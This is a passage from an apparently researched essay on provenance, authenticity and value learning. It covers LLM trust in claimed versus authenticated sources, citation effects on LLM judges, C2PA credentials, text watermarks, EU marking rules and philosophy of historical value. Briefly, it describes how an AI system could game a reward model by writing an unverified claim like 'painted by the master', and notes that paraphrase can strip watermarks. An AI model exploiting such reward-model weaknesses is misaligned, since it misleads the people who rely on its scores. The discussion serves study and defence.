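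This ranking is reasonable for dates of birth, but it may not suit provenance. A private individual, such as a painter's studio assistant, may know far more than a government agency about who painted a canvas. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference. This is a serious weakness for art, because many sale catalogues can copy a mistaken attribution from an earlier one, and the copies add no evidence. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between sources.

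In Kawada and Kellis's *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the claims were proposed answers to problems. For example, a model might read that a calculator gave 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. All nine models in the main arithmetic tests adopted wrong answers more often when these appeared as tool output than when they came from a user. All nine also adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", although they had only the user's word that a calculator had been used.

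Kawada and Kellis distinguish between claimed provenance, which is what a message states about its own origin, and authenticated provenance, which someone has established outside the text. Their argument for why the distinction matters is short:

1. Suppose an honest source and an impostor could both produce exactly the same text.

2. A model that receives only the text then has no way to tell which of them wrote it.

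3. So anyone who can write that text gains whatever extra trust the model gives to the honest source.

An AI system that writes the descriptions a reward model scores could get the model to treat a painting as authentic just by writing "painted by the master".

Kawada and Kellis suggest using cryptography. A genuine tool can compute a tag from its message and a secret key, then attach the tag to the message for software outside the model to check. An impostor without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag.

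A model may still rely on a claim that it has rejected in a check. In logic problems, the models adopted wrong answers 93–100% of the time, even though they had rejected the same answers when asked to check them separately. If this extends to art, a model might recognise that a certificate is doubtful and still value the canvas as an original. This suggests that software should remove claims that fail a check instead of leaving them in the description with a warning.

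*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that warnings are not enough. The researchers built 450 tasks in which a language model agent must choose its next action, and they marked the same piece of information as either trusted or untrusted. Changing the mark changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the information conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the information supported it.

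For conflicting information, switching the mark from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of the choices and introduced errors in 1.2%. But conflicting information marked as untrusted still lowered the score for the correct action by 1.1 points on a log-odds scale, about half the 2.1-point drop when it was marked as trusted. An explicit rule about which sources to trust reduced errors caused by untrusted information from 14.9% to 9.5%.

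An old preference's influence can stay hidden when the model answers correctly. In one case, a traveller asked for two bags, while an old preference on file said four. The model correctly chose two, but when the researchers deleted the traveller's request, it chose four. When they deleted the old preference as well, it returned to two. The marks in this audit were only words in the prompt, and Liao, Huang and colleagues say they did not test a real channel for verified sources.

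### Citations that nobody checks

A citation is a claim that evidence exists elsewhere. It is useful because a reader can look up the source, but a judge who can't do so sees only that a citation is present. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared how researchers and four LLM judges chose between pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. Only the researchers had access to the cited sources.

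An answer's citations are more diverse when they are spread over many sources instead of repeating a few. In the larger dataset, with 12,249 comparisons, human judges were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's. For the LLM judges, the increase was 5.2 to 7.5 points.

The total number of citations had a less consistent effect. An increase of one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points with humans and by 12.8 points with Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained as a reward model. The effect was smaller for Llama and not statistically significant for the other two. So LLM judges don't simply reward long lists of references. The analysis controlled for an answer's length and how much of its content was unique, but other differences between the answers could explain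 part of the results.

Art dealers also cite evidence, listing a painting's earlier owners, exhibitions and mentions in books. If a preference model treated these lists the way these judges treated citations, it would score a painting higher for a varied list, even if nobody had verified it. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, people penalised answers when the citations did not match the answer's own reference list. A model could learn to check for such mismatches from the text alone, but a careful forger would pass the check.

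### Signed files

A digital signature can authenticate a statement. Software computes a short summary of a file, and the signer signs that summary with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

C2PA is an open standard that uses signatures to record where media files come from. Camera makers and photo-editing software use it, and Anthropic attaches these records, called Content Credentials, to image files that its model Claude produces or processes. A valid credential is strong evidence of who signed a file, and it can record which tool made or edited it. It is weaker evidence of what the file shows, because a camera's signature is equally valid on a photograph of a painting, of a poster of the painting, or of a picture on a screen.

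A screenshot or a change of file format can also strip an image's credential, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A model can therefore infer very little about where an image came from when the credential is missing.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark is part of the text, so it remains when someone copies and pastes the words. Language models often choose at random between words that would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which a secret key and the preceding words determine these choices. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices match it.

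A simplified case shows why length matters. Suppose a passage contains 100 choices between two equally good words, and the model always picks the word that the key selects. If someone then rewrites 40 of those choices, the other 60 still match the key and about half of the rewritten ones match by luck, for a total of about 80. A text written without the key would match about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 matches would be six standard deviations above average and very unlikely to be luck.

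If a text has 10 choices and 4 are rewritten, we expect 8 matches. A text written without the key would match at least that often about 5% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters of the European rules discussed a threshold for short texts with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Rewriting also weakens the watermark in longer texts. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarking at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, although a light edit of a long document usually won't.

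A watermark from Claude shows that Claude probably chose many of the words. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it can't identify text from another company's model, which would use a different key. If a poet asks Claude to translate her poem, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even though the images and ideas are hers. Readers who care about the creative act would want to know what each of them contributed.

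The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a human wrote a text, because someone may have paraphrased AI output or used a model that doesn't add watermarks. Watermarks are therefore poorly suited to the preference psychologists have measured, since most people in those experiments favoured human work and watermarks can only identify AI work.

### The marking duty in Europe

European law now requires marks of this kind. According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) attributes this grace period to an amending law of July.

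Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use these systems to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. For evidently artistic or fictional works, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's main methods are signed, time-stamped metadata and watermarks that people can't perceive. Companies may also keep logs of generated text or store digital fingerprints of images and sound, but these are not enough on their own. About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, according to Anthropic.

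In early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for its current models and several older ones. Some of the older models may not apply them reliably when a developer changes certain settings. Only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, could use Anthropic's watermark detector, so most people building a preference dataset could not yet check a text for Claude's watermark themselves.

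The law should make it easier to establish that a new file came from an AI system, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a person made something. It also doesn't help with paintings A and B, since neither came from an AI system.

### From the file to the object

Suppose a museum photographs painting A and signs both the photograph and a statement that the master painted it. The signature proves that the museum made the statement, but not that the statement is true or that the canvas now in a saleroom is the one in the photograph. If a thief replaces A with B, the file is unchanged and the signature remains valid.

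The museum could add a microscopic scan of the surface for a buyer to compare with the canvas on offer. This should expose any ordinary copy, because its cracks and fibres will differ at some scale. A perfect duplicate would match the scan, so only continuous custody since the master painted the original could identify it, and the buyer would have to trust everyone who had kept it.

Nobody made such a record in Vermeer's studio, so a credential issued today for a seventeenth-century painting can only record what experts now believe. In 1937 the Boymans Museum could have honestly signed a false statement that Vermeer painted *Emmaus*. Paper records have the same weakness and are easier to fake. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Drewe gave false histories to paintings by the forger John Myatt by planting invented documents in archives, including the Tate's. Signed and time-stamped archives would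 have made this much harder, since a letter supposedly from the 1950s would have had no entry dated before Drewe's visit.

A preference model should therefore receive the statement "painted by the master" along with who made it, whether software outside the model has verified the record's signature, and how someone linked the record to this particular canvas. The input also needs a separate value for "unknown". Almost no old painting has a signed record dating from when it was painted, so a model that treated a missing record as the sign of a copy would undervalue nearly every original in a museum.

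## Is a preference for origin a value to learn or a bias to remove?

A reliable record of who made something doesn't settle whether a model should use that record. Haverals and Martin use "attribution bias" for judges' tendency to choose the same passage more often because it is labeled as human-written. Philosophers such as Dutton hold that caring how someone made a work is part of appreciating it. *Synthetic Disenchantment* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), sides with them about AI works that look just like human ones. It calls people who value the AI works less "anthropocentric but not misguided".

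The disagreement matters in practice because developers now train reward models to ignore attributes that seem irrelevant. If they include origin among these attributes, the training would remove both a prejudice about where an essay came from and a love of originals.

### Two definitions of bias

Many researchers count any response to an irrelevant attribute as bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one that gives the same average score before and after any change that preserves an answer's facts and logic. One attribute it tests is the author's stated social identity. The definition clearly covers changing the name at the top of an essay. It applies less clearly to a catalogue entry, because replacing "painted by the master" with "painted by a copyist" changes a fact.

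*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also treats responses to origin labels as bias. LLM judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as LLM-written, and ranked answers from an unknown source last. Their explanations almost never mentioned authorship. This omission would be a fault even where origin is relevant, because nobody can challenge an unstated reason.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead defines bias as a systematic gap between a judge's predictions and people's choices. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, reversing the true labels raised GPT-4's share of people's choices by about 14 points. A judge that ignored the labels and predicted the midpoint both times would count as biased, because its predictions would be about 7 points too high with true labels and 7 too low with reversed ones. The language models' predictions were 18 points too low with true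 labels and about 3 too high with reversed ones.

This definition suits a preference model better, because the model is meant to predict what people prefer. But it treats people's choices as correct, so a judge that accurately reproduced their racial prejudices would pass.

### How training methods decide what is irrelevant

Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, leaves the decision to a language model:

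1. The language model lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.

2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one listed attribute, and the reward model learns to notice the difference.

3. The reward model also trains on pairs marked as ties. Some are two answers placed under an unrelated question, and others match in all the listed attributes.

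Any attribute missing from the list counts as irrelevant, so nobody has to name the irrelevant ones. This works well for chatbots, and raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4 points. But suppose the list for paintings contains only composition, colour and condition. The catalogue entries for A and its perfect duplicate B match on every listed attribute, so training may treat them as a tie. If people choose A 90% of the time and the data contain one such tie for each real comparison, the best-fitting probability of choosing A falls to 70%, and the weight on origin falls from 2.2 to about 0.85.

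Srivastava and colleagues assume that the attributes that matter affect the reward in the same way whoever does the labelling. An object's origin may not meet this condition. In Gjersoe and colleagues' experiments, Americans preferred an original painting to its duplicate much more strongly than Indian respondents did. The two groups may simply have different values, without either being confused.

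Other methods rely on the researchers' own list of biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, name 12 types of bias and train judges on rejected answers that contain the corresponding features. One type is "beauty", a preference for attractive formatting. Formatting is irrelevant in their example, which asks whether 0.9 is greater than 0.11, but it would matter for a wedding invitation. *DynaCF* uses fixed rules to strip features such as formatting and tone from the preferred answer. If this greatly changes the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, the comparison may get as little as a tenth of its normal weight.

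In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) work without a list. They split the reward model's internal representation in two and compute the score from only one part. They train that part to predict people's choices while keeping as little other information as possible. They also train a second predictor to infer the choices from the other part, and adjust the representation until that predictor fails.

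If people consistently prefer originals, this method should keep that preference. Yang and colleagues report that the method also makes reward models less sensitive to length and flattery. But the training objective doesn't distinguish a value from a prejudice if both predict people's choices equally well.

Another method makes a cue useless for earning reward. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions, with half of the claims supporting the right answer and half a wrong one. A model can't gain by following such a claim, so it has to work out the answer. The method requires a right answer that doesn't depend on the cue. For paintings A and B, researchers would first have to decide whether the original is better, which is the point in dispute.

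Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that the training carries over to claims of expert authority, which would be a problem for art, where most attributions come from experts. Their validation results are mixed. After training, Qwen3-4B kept the same choice after a false expert claim 67% of the time, up from 55%. But it had apparently not learned to ignore experts, since it was right 89% of the time when the expert was right and 74% when the expert was wrong, a wider gap than before training (70% and 61%).

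### The case for removing it

One argument for removing the preference is that it rests on superstition. Liao and colleagues note that psychologists explain contagion as magical thinking, and mention a Barry Manilow fan club whose most valued items had "actually touched Barry". If fans pay more for a towel because they think something of Manilow remains in it, a model that learns their preference also learns the mistake behind it.

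Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate it with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill gave her the belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has a reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunkers compare natural selection to the pill. They claim that it shaped our values without tracking what is really valuable, so those values are unjustified. They might say that people recoil from a murderer's sweater because disgust evolved to protect them from germs.

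*Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023) offers a different argument, about the art market. In 2011, the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show Glenn Ligon's neon sculpture *Untitled* (2006), which spells out "America". The sculpture belonged to the Tate in London and ran on British voltage. Ligon suggested that the Brooklyn company that had made it should make an exact copy. The Whitney showed the copy under the original's title and date, as a loan from the Tate, and only the words "exhibition copy" in the wall text indicated that it was not the original. The Tate took its own sculpture down during the show, and someone presumably destroyed the copy afterward.

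Adler observes that a genuine Ligon neon has sold for almost $4 million, while a perfect copy from the same workshop would be worth no more than a neon sign. She concludes that authenticity is often arbitrary and ultimately "a mutually agreed upon fiction" that the market needs because copies are easy to make. On this view, a model that learned to value originals would have learned a pricing rule.

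The most general argument applies to every history-dependent value:

1. An object's past can affect its owner only through things that exist now, such as the canvas, the records and her memories.

2. If someone secretly replaces A with B and changes nothing else, none of these will affect her differently.

3. So she has lost nothing that matters.

### Replies

The conclusion in step 3 doesn't follow unless only things that affect a person can matter to her. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. A woman whose friends secretly despise her seems to be missing something, even if they pretend so well that she never finds out. Similarly, a collector who wanted the canvas that the master painted doesn't have it if B is on her wall. Someone who thinks only experiences matter will reject both examples, and the friendship example is more persuasive because most people care more about being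 loved than about owning an original. Still, the argument must establish that only experience counts before it can show that valuing the past is a mistake.

The superstition argument applies to only some of the reasons for preferring originals. Someone might admire A because the master solved a difficult problem in composing it, which is true and involves no magic. But Currie may be right that a perfect copy gives equal access to that achievement, so this reason supports telling the model who composed the picture more strongly than it supports paying extra for canvas A.

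A person can also endorse a preference that has an unimpressive cause. Someone may love jazz only because her older sister played it, but learning this gives her no reason to stop. The pill undermines the belief about baobabs because there is a fact about where the trees come from, and the pill would have caused the belief whatever that fact was. It is much less clear that there is an independent fact about whether she ought to love jazz.

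Dale and Saad make the related point that nobody can debunk etiquette in this way, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. This is also a reply to Adler, since showing that authenticity is a convention doesn't show that people are wrong to care about it. Adler's argument is strong for the Ligon, because the same company made both sculptures and the main difference was which one the artist and museums treated as the work. It is weaker for a painting that the master worked on for months.

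However, Dale and Saad warn that even if values are products of our attitudes, facts about their origins can undermine some of them. If the right values are those that people would keep after learning all the facts, then a value doesn't qualify if people would drop it on learning where it came from. A collector might stop caring about a sweater once she understood why it attracted her. So someone who says she would endorse a preference on reflection is making a prediction that could be wrong.

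### What a learner should do with a suspect value

A successful debunking argument removes a reason for a value without giving a reason for the opposite value. If belief in contagion turns out to explain part of the preference for A, a learner should become less confident about that part, but the finding is not evidence for B.

Dale and Saad advise that AI systems should err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, and that people should be able to correct them. They reason that a wrong change could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a right one wouldn't by itself make a dangerous system safe. They are concerned with catastrophes, but a milder version of the argument applies to originals. A museum wastes some storage space if its system wrongly keeps valuing A, but if the system wrongly stops valuing A and the museum throws it away, the museum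 can't get A back.

Caution is less attractive when keeping the old value harms someone. For example, a buyer who refuses a house because of the race of its previous owners does harm for as long as a system follows her preference. Dale and Saad acknowledge a similar limit to their proposal, which assumes that temporary inaction is safer than action. That assumption is false in combat or on a motorway.

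They also worry that a system trained to accept good debunking arguments would apply them too widely. For example, a system that learned to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts might dismiss the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Similarly, a system that stopped valuing the celebrity's sweater because nothing passes from a person into an object might also stop valuing a parent's ring, though many people treasure such rings without believing that anything of the parent passed into them.

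Ordinary human feedback probably wouldn't prevent this, since most annotators have never thought about debunking arguments. Dale and Saad prefer training a system to ask for approval before any high-stakes action. They also sketch a "parliament" of AI systems with different philosophical outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. A museum could require an empiricist, an admirer of achievement and a defender of touch to agree before it discarded A. A parliament that needs consensus might never act, and Dale and Saad report no tests of the idea.

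### Scores leave out the reason

A learner has to know the reason for a preference to judge whether that reason is good. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a single score can't provide the reason. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. A learner that watches her get the injection may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself.

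De Font-Reaulx proposes recording the two sources of value separately:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts

Here r(o) is the value an outcome o has in itself. Each impact is the expected value that o adds by making another outcome more or less likely.

Suppose a speculator and an art lover each value a painting's authenticity at 8. The speculator has r = 0, but authenticity raises her chance of a sale worth 10 from 10% to 90%, an impact of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The art lover has r = 8 and no plans to sell. A preference model that records only the total represents them identically. If the market collapses and authenticity no longer helps sell a painting, the speculator's value falls to 0 while the art lover's stays at 8.

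The formula works less well for keepsakes. Keeping a dead parent's ring can have no impact on the parent's life, so the learner would have to record the ring's value as part of r. That omits the reason the ring matters, which is that it belonged to the parent. A model of such values needs to link an object to its past as well as to future effects.

De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do when a value depends on a false belief. He imagines someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and asks whether an AI system should help them smoke.

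### Three tests

Knowing the reason lets a learner ask three questions about a preference for origin:

1. Is origin relevant to the question the person asked?

2. Would the preference survive full information?

3. Would the person want a system to act on it?

Researchers could partly answer the question about information by experiment. Suppose 90% of judges choose A over B, but only 75% do after reading an explanation of contagion. The Bradley–Terry weight on origin then falls from ln 9 (2.2) to ln 3 (1.1), so about half of it depended on something the explanation changed. Some judges might switch only to appear rational, so it would help to let them keep the painting they choose.

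When a teacher asks a model how well a student's essay is written, the author's name is irrelevant, and if she learned that it had changed the mark, she would presumably want the mark corrected. The simplest remedy is to hide the name. Popov recommends scrambling all metadata before grading, although he warns that watermarks and typical AI phrasing are harder to remove. He adds that averaging the marks of several models would reduce some of the bias. But if the teacher asks whether the student deserves credit for the essay, it matters a great deal who wrote it. She needs a separate answer to each question, because a single score would mix suspicion about authorship with a judgment of the prose.

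A buyer who asks for a painting by the master is asking for a particular origin. To be fully informed, she would need to know that B looks exactly the same, that no part of the master's spirit is in A, and what counts as authentic for this artist. If she still prefers A, the model should keep that preference, perhaps with a smaller weight. She would almost certainly want her agent to act on it, and an agent that bought B to save her money would have failed. A hotel manager who wants something attractive for the lobby hasn't asked for a particular origin, so B may be the better purchase for him.

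Suppose a jeweller offers to replace a woman's inherited ring with a copy in better gold. If she asks which ring to keep, the fact that hers was her father's is clearly relevant. She may refuse the swap even though she knows that nothing of him remains in the metal, so her preference doesn't depend on a false belief about contagion. If she learns that a repair shop mixed up two rings years ago and hers was never her father's, she may stop treasuring it. Her value would be the same, but she would have been wrong about which ring it applied to.

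Whether she wants a system to act on her attachment is a separate question. She might want it to insure the ring but not to spend her savings recovering it after a theft. If the ring mostly makes her sad, she may even want help caring about it less. Dale and Saad point out that people sometimes try to change what they want, as addicts do when they seek help.

These tests can't rule out every bad preference. The buyer who cares about the race of a house's previous owners may say that their race is relevant to her question, keep the preference after learning all the facts, and want her estate agent to act on it. The tests consider only her own preferences, but this preference is bad because of its effect on other people.

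In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the field for treating preferences as the final authority. They argue that the dominant approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore follow people's preferences. But expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead, which is some evidence that the approach is common.

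Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role. A teacher marking exams should ignore the names on them, even if she would rather favour a pupil she likes. An art adviser should tell a client what the evidence shows about a painting's past and respect her choice. An estate agent's system should refuse to select houses by the race of their previous owners, even if a buyer strongly prefers it. People still have to agree on these standards, and preference data can't replace that agreement.

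## What would a value learner get wrong if it ignored history?

A learner that ignores history treats two things as interchangeable whenever their present features match. If it only buys pictures for one collector, the worst result is that the collector ends up with good copies instead of originals. The same error does more harm when a system decides which buildings to demolish, which land to mine or who should keep a disputed car.

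### Replacing something good with something better

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. He gives three grounds for this. People value some things because they have a special relation to them. They value others as particular things, not only for the amount of value in them. And they should sometimes accept what they find instead of shaping everything to their own purposes.

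In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes (2013) quotes Cohen on an eraser he carried throughout his academic career. Cohen would have hated to lose it even if he could have replaced it with one of the same worn shape and dingy colour. He also objected to destroying a fine statue to make a slightly better one, because this treats the statue as a mere container for beauty. A learner that ignored history would make every such exchange, so a museum that followed it might eventually own nothing it started with, even though each exchange had raised its total score.

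Cohen accepted that his bias has a price and that a large enough improvement can outweigh it. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that reprints the essay, expresses this as a rule. If x and y are the values of the existing thing and its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra value that x has as an existing thing, people should replace x only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a statue is worth 10 and the extra value is always 3. The museum should refuse a replacement worth 12 but accept one worth 14. But if it mistakenly accepts the one worth 12, it should then refuse the one worth 14, since the improvement is only 2. Bader finds it strange that the mistake no longer needs correcting. He also asks whether the bias should work in reverse for bad things. If it did, people would have reason to replace something bad with something slightly worse, and could do so repeatedly.

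A consequentialist, who judges actions by the total value of their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases without any such bias. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can be part of an object's final value. An old college tradition may be worth more than the modern practice that would replace it. This reply suits a preference model, which could protect the tradition by giving its history a high enough score.

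Sass doubts that the reply covers everything. He imagines an old building, valuable for its history, and a proposed office block of equal value. Many people would regret demolishing the old building more than never building the new one. If they are right, the score would also have to depend on which building already exists. The consequentialist can answer that these people really think the old building is worth more. Either way, a learner that counted only the buildings' present usefulness and beauty would be too willing to demolish the old one.

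### Which things to keep

A bias towards existing things differs from a preference for originals because, once painting A and its duplicate B both exist, the bias applies equally to both. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, shows that it can even favour a fake over the original. Suppose scholars find a supposed second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* that was written by the medieval philosopher Averroes. It has some value of its own. But Nebel thinks people would have reason to exchange it for Aristotle's lost book if they could, whereas Cohen's view gives them only a reason to keep the fake.

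Nebel calls Cohen's view existential conservatism, because it applies to anything that exists and is valuable for its own sake. He thinks it covers too much, since nobody needs to preserve a sandcastle forever or prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has a narrower view, that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. Nebel calls this attitudinal conservatism. It handles the fake *Poetics* better, since people need time to become attached to a new discovery. It also suits preference learning, because people's attachments affect their choices. But Nebel objects that he has some reason to preserve opera, which he doesn't value, and that people have reason to preserve wilderness that nobody has ever visited. A learner that relied only on its judges' attachments would leave both unprotected if none of the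 judges cared about them.

Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we have reason to keep things we are attached to, even those of little value such as Cohen's eraser, because losing them would be painful. But on its own, this account gives a learner no reason to avoid a swap that the owner will never discover, because the owner would feel no pain.

Nebel's own proposal is object-affecting conservatism, the view that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, people have reason to preserve it when and because its survival is good for it. A replacement doesn't make up for the loss, since many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for a thing than never existing.

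The proposal is most convincing for people. A learner that looked only at present features would assign no loss to replacing a woman's husband with an exact duplicate. Nebel says the husband's death would be bad for him, and the duplicate's existence doesn't change that. Matthes adds that her love wouldn't transfer to the duplicate, partly because she shares no history with it. It is much less clear that anything can be good or bad for a painting. Nebel is inclined to think that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, but accepts that others may reasonably disagree.

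### Restored landscapes

Companies sometimes offer to replace a landscape instead of an object. In *Faking Nature* (1982), Elliot considers a company that wants to mine sand dunes and promises to restore them afterwards. He uses the term "restoration thesis" for the claim that restoring the dunes would make up for the damage. Such promises carried political weight at the time. Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about the companies' reclamation work.

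Elliot assumes for the sake of argument that the restoration is perfect. He still thinks the restored dunes are worth less, because people value wild land partly for not being made by humans. Suppose a learner scores land by its species, rock formations and beauty. If it scores both the untouched and the restored dunes at 10 each and values the minerals at 1, mining looks like a gain of 1. But if 3 of the original 10 points depend on nobody having disturbed the dunes, the restored dunes are worth 7, and mining is a loss of 2.

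Elliot supports this with a character called John, who loves wilderness. In one case, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through it. In another, a captor takes him to a convincing plastic forest. In a third, he walks through a real forest that people replanted after strip-mining, and he believes it is ancient. Elliot thinks the replanted forest is far better than the plastic one, but still not what John wants.

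An object's past can also make it worse. Elliot describes a delicate bone carving that its owner treasures until he learns that a person was killed for the bone. A learner that ignored history would keep recommending the carving.

National parks stay wild only because of deliberate policy, but Elliot argues that this doesn't make them artificial. What matters, he says, is a forest's unbroken connection with its past, and a park boundary protects this connection without replacing anything inside it. This seems right, though it makes naturalness a matter of degree, as Elliot accepts.

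*“Faking Nature”: A Review* objects that forgery is a kind of deception and restoration is not. It argues that Elliot could not have made his case if he had written "reproduction" instead of "fake". The point about deception is fair when a company restores land openly. But another of Elliot's examples involves no deception. A council engineer tells a man that a sewer must go through the spot where his sculpture stands, and offers him an exact replica. The man knows what he is getting and still doesn't regard it as full compensation.

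The review also objects that natural areas are not more valuable just because some people value them more. That is a good objection to Elliot's conclusion about value, but to predict people's choices, a preference model would still need information about which land is natural.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, also rejects the comparison with forgery and distinguishes malicious restoration, which people use to justify damaging nature, from benevolent restoration, which is more like repairing a damaged painting. A learner that ignores history can handle the benevolent kind. If it scores an abandoned mine 1 and a replanted forest 7, it will correctly recommend planting. It goes wrong when it treats the promise of a replanted forest as a reason to clear an ancient one.

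### When several objects share the same history

A learner could also make the opposite mistake and treat every object as irreplaceable because each has a unique past. It would then never exchange anything. Matthes describes someone who keeps every item he has ever handled because each has its own connection with his life. Matthes thinks this person mistakes differences between objects for differences in value.

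Matthes calls an object irreplaceable if nothing else could be valuable in the same way, and many things that people value for their history don't meet this condition. If a family treasures several heirlooms because they belonged to a great-grandmother, one of them may be as good as another. One fan may want any guitar that Jimi Hendrix played, while another wants only the one he played at Woodstock. The history matters to both fans, but only the second would refuse to trade the Woodstock guitar for another that Hendrix played.

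Matthes also imagines a world in which objects sometimes split in two, as cells do. A man is holding his grandfather's ring when it becomes two rings with the same past. He has no reason to prefer either, but he can still treasure both for their history, so an object doesn't have to be irreplaceable to have historical value. Being irreplaceable also isn't enough to give an object historical value. People might value the last umbrella in the world only for keeping off the rain.

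Two objects can be interchangeable and still both be worth keeping. If two Andy Warhol prints are valuable in the same way, a collector can accept either, but burning one would be bad. A learner therefore has to estimate both how well one object can replace another and how much people would lose if one disappeared.

According to Matthes, historically valuable objects all connect people with a past they can't visit. For example, someone who sees the desk where Thomas Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence is seeing something that was there in the eighteenth century. In his dissertation, Matthes concludes that the reasons to preserve such things depend on reasons to engage with them, and that nobody would have reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if no one could ever engage with it. On this view, if a learner sealed every original in a vault forever, there would be no reason to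 keep preserving them. Nebel would presumably disagree, since he sees reason to protect wilderness that nobody will visit.

Thomas (2021), in *Authenticity and Contact Value*, extends this account beyond the past. He argues that an object can be valuable because it puts people in indirect contact with anything they admire. He describes three kinds of connection:

- Causal: the object affected the admired thing or was affected by it, as when Picasso held a paintbrush.

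- Purposeful: someone used or made the object for a certain end, as Lincoln used his pen to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

- Symbolic: the object represents something, as a flag represents a country.

Other relations don't count. A rock that weighs as much as Lincoln did gives nobody a valuable connection with him.

Thomas argues that authenticity itself adds no value. It only confirms that an object has a property it seems to have, and that property may or may not matter. People want a typewriter that really belonged to Ernest Hemingway, but few of them care whether it is a genuine Royal Quiet Deluxe.

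Contact value also explains the appeal of a moon rock, which the psychologists' accounts of achievement and contagion did not. The rock connects people with a place they can't easily reach. But contact value depends on who is judging and what else is available to them. Thomas notes that it would be odd to focus on a trinket from a distant friend while the friend is visiting. The trinket and its past don't change during the visit, so a learner could not work out how much the trinket matters at that moment even from a complete record of it.

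### Theft, consent and copied work

The past also affects who has a right to what. Suppose Brown owns a car, and Jones has $5,000 and spends it all on the car. Brown now has $5,000 and Jones has the car. In another world, Brown starts with the car and $5,000, Jones has nothing, and Jones steals the car. The final holdings are the same, but in the second world Jones should return the car.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used this kind of difference to criticise what he called end-state principles, which judge a distribution only by who has what. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended a historical principle, under which people are entitled to what they hold if they acquired it justly from nature or received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers how to put past injustices right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political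 Philosophy* calls this his historical entitlement doctrine.

A learner given only final holdings would have to give the purchase and the theft the same score. If it scored more equal holdings higher, it would make a worse mistake in the second world, where the theft makes holdings more equal. It would score the theft as an improvement and returning the car as a change for the worse.

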